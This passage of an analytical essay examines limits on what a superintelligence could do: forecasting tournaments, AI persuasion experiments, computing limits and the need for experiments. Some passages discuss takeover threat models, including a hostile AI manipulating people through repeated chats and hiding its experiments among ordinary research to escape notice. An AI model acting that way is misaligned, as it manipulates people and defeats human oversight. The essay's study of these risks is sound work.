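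To prove that chaos limits performance at a task, one would therefore have to show that every good way of doing the task depends on predicting chaotic motion far ahead, with no chance to correct errors along the way. Heninger's calculation shows this for keeping a ball among the disks without touching it, but not for scoring well at pinball.

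## Predicting and influencing people

Human society is the system that matters most for the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. Some computer scientists think extra intelligence would give an AI little advantage in predicting or influencing it, either because society can't be predicted far ahead or because people already forecast and persuade about as well as anything could. Tournaments and experiments have since tested parts of both claims.

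### Intelligence and long-term plans

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), accept that AI will surpass people at engineering, hacking and at least some parts of science. They doubt that it would have much advantage in running a company or a country. Over short periods, a clever forecaster with plenty of data can easily beat a rule of thumb. But uncertainty grows with time, and in a chaotic enough system even the cleverest forecaster eventually does no better than the rule of thumb.

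They therefore expect AI to make a better engineer than chief executive. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a ten-year business strategy until much of the ten years has passed. In their thought experiment, a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competes with a company run entirely by AI. If greater intelligence improves long-term planning only slightly, the all-AI company gains little from having an AI chief executive. For the same reason, people assisted by AIs with short-term goals could compete successfully against a hostile AI with long-term goals.

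Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men in the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

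They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They think it unlikely that companies, which pay their leaders so much, are all choosing badly.

The figures are weak evidence about what a far more intelligent leader could achieve. Many of the highest scorers may prefer medicine to management. Chief executives of larger companies have higher average scores, which suggests that intelligence is useful in the job. The differences between these groups are also tiny compared with the difference between a person and a superintelligence.

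One reader of the essay objects that scientists have long-term goals too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. Another reader points out that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that people could not match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists.

Their argument is strongest against plans that nobody can revise. An AI chief executive could change its strategy every month, much as a controller corrects a pinball after every bounce. It would then need to predict only the next month well, and small monthly gains might compound. But some decisions, such as starting a war, are hard to reverse, so their long-term consequences matter from the start.

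### Are people already near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger claim about human ability in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They write that in many areas chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". A reader commenting on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes two predictions that follow from this. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

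Narayanan and Kapoor also call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that this is true almost by definition, because any improvement in the AI also improves the person who uses it. A fairer test is whether the person still contributes anything. In chess, teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but the human partner no longer contributes anything.

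The reply also argues that we can't tell how random the world is from our present level of understanding. Researchers' attempts to predict protein shapes had stalled at about 40% accuracy until AlphaFold did much better, so the apparent limit was only a limit of human understanding. This is a good reason to be cautious about claims of a ceiling. But a protein usually folds the same way every time, whereas an election happens only once and may be decided by accidents.

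### What a forecasting score can reveal

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will fall this year. If it falls, the outcome counts as 1 and the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it survives, the outcome counts as 0 and the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (An older version counts both possible outcomes and so doubles every score, which is why random guessing scored 0.5 in Tetlock's tournament.)

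Even a perfect judge of probabilities cannot score zero when the outcome depends on chance. If the real chance of the government falling is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part comes from chance, and the second from the forecaster's mistake. If the real chance is 70%, the best possible average is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, so a ten-point mistake adds only 0.01 to the average.

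If people are near the ceiling, most of their score comes from the first part. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat constant guesses of 50% by 0.13, which implies an average score of about 0.12. A perfect forecaster would get this score if every event had either an 86% or a 14% chance of happening. A mediocre forecaster would also get it in a fully predictable world by always putting 65% on the right answer. Because nobody observes *p*, the score alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

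The best evidence there for a low limit on prediction comes from a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which compared betting markets with simple statistical models of American football. One test used only games between a team that usually won and a team that usually lost. A model that knew only which team was at home had a typical error of 15.1 points. Adding each team's record of wins and losses cut this to 13.5, and the best betting market, which drew on everything its traders knew, reached 13.0. In predicting films' box-office takings, markets beat a simple model by only about 6%.

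The remaining 13 points could come from chance or from information that neither the traders nor the models had, such as how well each player slept. The study cannot separate the two. Football is a special case because salary caps and other rules keep the teams evenly matched. The Metaculus forecasters' lead over guessing was about three times as large as the markets' lead in football, but part of it comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so it does not show that world events leave more room for better predictions.

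Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He guesses how accurate forecasting could get by analogy with earlier advances, including the progress of chess programs after they beat the world champion. By his figures, when a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, an AI at that ceiling would on average give it between 54% and 62%. He admits that the calculation is rough, and we can't tell from chess how much of politics is chance. The range is still useful, because even 62% is far below the forecast of a mind that nearly always knows what will happen.

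### AI in forecasting tournaments

Until recently, professional forecasters clearly beat AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the results of four quarterly contests between them on Metaculus, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals won all four, though their lead in one could plausibly have been luck. Their largest lead came in the last contest. When Metaculus (2026) launched a new benchmark in February, its chief executive said that AI models were still not better than the professionals. The company projected that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027.

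ForecastBench, another benchmark, uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about series of numbers such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction platforms. In March 2026 its organisers began to report results on a scale where coin-flip guessing scores 50% and perfect foresight 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that superforecasters led on both kinds of question at that point.

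By July that lead had largely disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The data therefore can't distinguish their accuracy, but that doesn't show they are equally accurate.

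The institute acknowledges another weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that machines that keep improving are being compared with a fixed record of human performance. The complaint is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

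The scores on market questions are also less impressive than they look, because entrants receive the current market price and can copy it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had received. None reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested, since a few of so many would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but they too may owe much of their accuracy on these questions to the traders who set the price.

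On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang says he spent less than 150 hours on the winning system and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

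The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The forecaster still thinks AI has come close to human performance, mainly because it can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, an AI read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board.

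These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which would still hold if AI levelled off at or just above the level of the best people. Nobody has yet shown an AI clearly beating a well-equipped team of trained forecasters. But the prediction looks much less likely to be right than it did in the middle of 2025, when the professionals were winning easily. If AI systems keep improving on the same questions over the next few years, people were not near the limit. A plateau just above the human level would suggest that the limit is close to human performance, although another kind of system might still get past it.

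### From four months to several years

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. A small lead at that range is weak evidence of how well an AI would predict three to five years ahead, where accuracy on political questions falls towards chance. In simple chaotic systems, small errors double at regular intervals. If, for illustration, small errors about world politics doubled every six months, a forecaster who halved the starting error could predict only six months further ahead. Winning a tournament may take a much smaller improvement than halving the error.

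The superforecasters' lead at 300 days shows that skill still matters within a year, but whether AI has extended the range to several years is hard to test. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one commercial system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and it gave a 7% chance. Nobody can score that forecast for another 14 years, and even then a single result would hardly show whether 7% was right. A forecaster at a British AI startup told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a proper test.

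How hard a question is to predict depends on more than how far ahead it looks. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 20 years, because those people are already alive. Alexander suggests that someone who understood AI and economics well enough might also be able to predict whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. A superintelligence could be far better than people at questions like these but no better at predicting who will win an election in 2050.

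An AI could win a forecasting tournament such as the Metaculus Cup and still be a poor strategist, because tournaments reward a different kind of forecast from the kind a planner needs. To choose between policies, a planner has to predict what would happen under each, including the ones nobody adopts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at them.

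### Can AI out-persuade experts?

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that intelligence helps much with manipulation. They pointed out that being cleverer than a dog doesn't make it much easier to get the dog to give up a bone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations.

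In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. AI persuaders moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat did, and every group of human persuaders moved it less:

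| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate analysis, which put AI's lead over the debaters before coaching at 6.0 points.

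The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching produced the best human result in the study, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI's.

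The AI's lead depended on how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like a speed advantage than a qualitative one. It also gives Barak and Edelman some support, since the AI's other abilities gave it no lead over skilled debaters when length and speed were similar.

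Partners who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per participant and the AI by 21.3 pence.

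Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, usually about ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

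The experiments count strongly against the idea that experts are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in short typed conversations with strangers. They don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about getting people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. The prediction also covers people using simple tools, but the experiments stopped everyone from pasting in text. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might have closed much of the gap with the AI. Nobody has shown how AI would compare with a skilled negotiator meeting someone in person, or with a friend or family doctor. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

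### Persuasion without detailed prediction

Chaos in the brain may protect people from precise manipulation, as Heninger and Johnson suggest, but the AI in these experiments did not need to overcome it. The researchers had told it to offer relevant facts and arguments, which persuades many people without a detailed model of any of them. Of the participants who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from. A campaign could use those percentages without knowing which individuals would change their minds, as an astronomer can give the odds of each star's escape without following its path.

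Chaos would matter more for the kind of manipulation that AI Impacts calls ridiculous, in which one carefully chosen remark sets off a long chain of events. Such a plan depends on how particular people respond at every step. If each of ten people had a 48% chance of responding as planned, independently of the others, the plan would work about once in 1,500 attempts. Making it reliable would require far better predictions of each person's response.

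An AI that wanted lasting influence could instead talk to the same people repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. The AI could see how each person responded and adjust what it said next, so it would not have to predict their reactions months ahead. The researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations keep the effect from fading or make it grow.

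## Physical limits on computing and the need for experiments

A superintelligence would need a computer to run on, and physics limits how much any computer can do with a given amount of energy. Present computers are so far below these limits that future ones could do vastly more with the same energy. Whether an AI could use that extra computation to replace laboratory experiments depends on how fast the amount of computation needed grows with the size of the problem.

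### The minimum energy to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*k* × *T* × ln 2

joules of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, or about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that this is because the basic laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, the difference between the two cases must survive somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. A step that loses no information doesn't have to produce this heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation with reversible steps like this, though ordinary chips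 don't work that way.

Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy that a modern logic gate uses each time it switches at 1,000 to a million times Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a higher range of 35,000 to 35 million times. By the same paper's figures, fetching one bit from memory takes about 30 times as much energy as a calculation with 16-bit numbers. The most efficient supercomputer in the June TOP500 ranking (2026) does about 73 billion high-precision calculations per joule. An ideal machine could erase nearly five billion bits with the energy this supercomputer uses for one such calculation.

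Engineers could not close the whole gap with current kinds of chips, because switches need extra energy to work reliably and a chip must keep charging its wires. Ho and colleagues estimate that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold improvement would take about two decades. The estimate excludes reversible designs, so an AI that made those practical could go further.

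Computers could also use more energy. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) calculates that data centres used about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024. Sharma uses 10¹⁶ watts as a round figure for the power a planet receives from its star. A civilisation with that much power could give its computers more than 200,000 times as much as data centres used in 2024. If its chips were also 200 times as efficient, it would have about 40 million times as much computing. For a problem that needs twice as much computing with each added unit, that is enough for about 25 more units.

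### The fastest possible computer

Energy also limits speed. To change a bit, a computer has to move from one physical state to a distinguishably different one, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this that depends on the energy available. Lloyd shows that a computer with energy *E* can do at most

2*E* / (π*ħ*)

operations a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and devotes all the energy in its mass to computing. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², that is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Adding processors would not help, because each would have a smaller share of the energy and would run more slowly.

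Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. His figure was *c*²/*h*, where *h* is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, which is exactly a quarter of Lloyd's. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle.

The fastest machine in TOP500's November 2026 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, does 2.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The ultimate laptop would do about 10³² times as many operations, although each of LineShine's calculations takes many simple operations. Nobody knows how to build anything like the laptop, which would be hotter than the centre of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* also derives tighter limits, a thousand times lower for computers that do many operations at once and a billion times lower for those that do them one after another. A more realistic machine that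 stored each bit in an atomic nucleus could do up to 10³⁹ operations a second, one after another.

### Trying every key

Even this much room does not make every problem solvable. Suppose someone wants to find an encryption key 256 bits long by trying every possibility. There are 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If each trial erases just one bit at room temperature, at Landauer's minimum cost, the search needs

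1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules

The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for nearly 3 × 10²² years. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvins, about the temperature of deep space, would cut the energy needed by a factor of 100, which makes no practical difference.

Shorter keys are much less secure against such a searcher. At the same minimum energy per key, trying all 2¹²⁸ keys of half the length would take about 10¹⁸ joules, which the world uses in 14 hours.

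A reversible computer would escape Landauer's limit, but not the limit on speed. If it had the mass of the Earth and worked at Bremermann's limit, it could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take about 10⁷² years. A longer key can therefore protect a secret even against a computer this powerful, unless the attacker finds a better method than trying every key or steals the key.

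### How much a falling apple reveals

Computing power is not much use without data, but Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much one can learn from very little data. In his parable *That Alien Message* (2008), stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture of another universe. Further pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. A civilisation with many Einsteins works out much of that universe's physics from the first three, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

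Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He allows that Newton's theory might still be its leading hypothesis. A computational physicist who writes as titotal called this claim "wrong, or at least misleading" in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*

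Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. On average, one more bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore be enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits, but the bits have to be relevant. In the fifteenth of a second or so between a webcam's first and third frames, an apple dropped from rest falls about 2 centimetres. At the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton's law are around one part in a billion, so over that distance they come to less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect.

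A superintelligence might invent general relativity by thinking about mathematics, as Yudkowsky says, but it would have no reason to prefer the theory to Newton's simpler one until it saw something Newton's theory could not explain. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit also assumes a reasoner with infinite computing power, much like AIXI.

### Why exact chemistry costs so much

An AI with internet access could look up the laws of physics instead of having to rediscover them. As titotal has pointed out, using them is much harder. Naam's example was the Schrödinger equation, which takes too much computation to solve exactly for more than a few electrons.

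Electrons repel one another, so one cannot work out where each is likely to be without considering all the others. The equation's solution, the wave function, has to give a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. If we divide space into a grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all, one electron needs 1,000 numbers, two need a million and three need a billion. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and would need 10⁸⁴ numbers. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these arrangements are equivalent, but more than 10⁵⁴ different ones remain. If we ignore that reduction, each extra electron multiplies the count by 1,000, so a computer with a million times the memory could handle only two more electrons.

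Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wave function with the density of the electrons. The density is a single number at each point in space, however many electrons there are. In principle the density determines the energy, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, so chemists approximate it.

If *N* is the size of the system, the cost of DFT typically grows as *N*³. Coupled cluster, a more accurate method that chemists often use as a standard, has a version whose cost grows as *N*⁷:

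| Growth in cost | Extra cost of doubling the system | Gain from a million times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| *N*³ | 8 times | A system 100 times as large |
| *N*⁷ | 128 times | A system about 7 times as large |

Even a method with polynomial cost can therefore gain very little from a millionfold increase in computing.

titotal gives the example of calculating a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap helps to determine the colour of an LED and how well a solar cell absorbs light. Suppose a simple form of DFT takes one minute for 100 electrons, and a more accurate method called GW takes 100 minutes. For 1,000 electrons, DFT would take about 17 hours and GW about two years. For 10,000, DFT would take two years and GW 19,000 years. In a 2006 comparison, the simple form of DFT was often wrong by a factor of two or more. The best version of GW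 was sometimes almost exact, but it was off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

On this view, an AI that designed a complicated new technology by calculation alone would have to build approximations on approximations, and the result would probably not work the first time. The AI would also lack information about the particular materials being used. A piece of silicon contains impurities that change its properties, and somebody has to measure them. Similarly, no amount of computing would reveal the name of a stranger's first cat if the AI had seen nothing related to that name.

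There must be some limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, as titotal says, but nobody knows where it is. The failures of present methods do not show that those methods are close to it. An AI could also avoid having to predict every material by choosing ones whose properties are easy to calculate, much as protein designers choose sequences that fold easily.

Quantum computers might also help. Gwern suggests that one with a few hundred qubits, the quantum version of bits, might simulate chemistry that is intractable on ordinary computers. Qubits can store a wave function without a separate memory cell for each of its numbers. But each reliable qubit may require many unreliable ones, and no known quantum method quickly finds the lowest-energy state of every molecule.

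### Learned models of molecules

Machine learning has already changed the trade-off between accuracy and computation. In 2023 titotal noted that programs trained on DFT results could be faster than DFT but no more accurate. Researchers at Microsoft avoided this limitation in June 2025 with Skala, a neural network that supplies the unknown part of DFT's formula. They trained it on results from more accurate methods that need much more computation. In a standard test, on the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, its average error was about 1 kilocalorie per mole, roughly half that of the best conventional forms of DFT. Skala needed about as much computation as the less demanding conventional forms.

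This is a large improvement, but chemists often need greater accuracy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the energy barrier to a reaction changes its predicted speed about fivefold. The training data consisted mainly of small molecules made of light elements, so the test is weak evidence of how well Skala would do on metals or crystals.

Other programs, called learned interatomic potentials, leave out the electrons and predict the forces between atoms directly. The force on an atom depends mostly on its neighbours, so the computing time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. A millionfold increase in computing could handle a system about a million times as large. In May 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released more than 100 million DFT calculations for training such programs. The calculations took about six billion processor-hours.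 According to the laboratory, a trained potential can give results of similar quality about 10,000 times faster than DFT.

These potentials reproduce the errors of the DFT calculations they are trained on, and they can add other errors in conditions unlike those in their training data. In 2025 Bowen Deng and colleagues published tests of three widely used potentials on surfaces, crystal defects and other cases where atoms are in unusual positions. All three systematically underestimated the energies and forces, because their training data came mostly from atoms near their resting positions. A small amount of extra data corrected much of the error.

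A more intelligent AI might need fewer examples to learn the same chemistry, and it could choose more useful ones. It could often get them from compute-intensive calculations on small systems instead of from a laboratory. If no feasible calculation is reliable for the material, it will need an experiment.

### Which delays intelligence can shorten

Calculation can be useful long before it is accurate enough to replace experiments. Suppose one candidate material in 1,000 has the properties an engineer wants. Finding one by testing candidates at random would take about 1,000 experiments on average. Suppose also that a rough calculation accepts 90% of the good candidates and only 1% of the bad ones. About one in 12 of the candidates it accepts will work, so the engineer needs about 12 experiments on average instead of 1,000.

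When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the time a project takes depends more on the number of rounds than on the number of tests. A project with 12 rounds, each with three months of planning and analysis followed by three months of waiting for the result, would last six years. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in just over three years, because it would still have to wait 12 times. Thinking even faster would save almost no more time, but if the AI used better judgement to choose its experiments and needed only four rounds, it would finish in about a year.

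An AI may also be able to shorten the wait itself, by building more sensitive instruments that detect an effect sooner or by running many experiments in parallel. Both would help with one of Amodei's limiting factors, the slowness of the outside world. Yudkowsky's webcam example suggests that people may also have missed things they could learn from existing data, in which case no new experiment is necessary.

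According to titotal, the remaining experiments matter because they take time, produce mistakes and give people a chance to notice what a hostile AI is doing. That is a reason to watch for such experiments, but it does not guarantee safety, because an AI could choose a plan that required little new science or hide its tests among ordinary research.

Some experiments take a long time because the process they study is slow. To find out whether a hip implant lasts 20 years, engineers can wear it out faster in a machine, but they need evidence that the machine reproduces what happens inside a patient. Without that evidence for a new material, even a superintelligence may have to wait years to be sure. Distance also causes delays. A command from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach a probe on Mars. An AI could avoid many of these delays by putting a copy of itself on the probe, but the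 copy's findings would take just as long to reach Earth.
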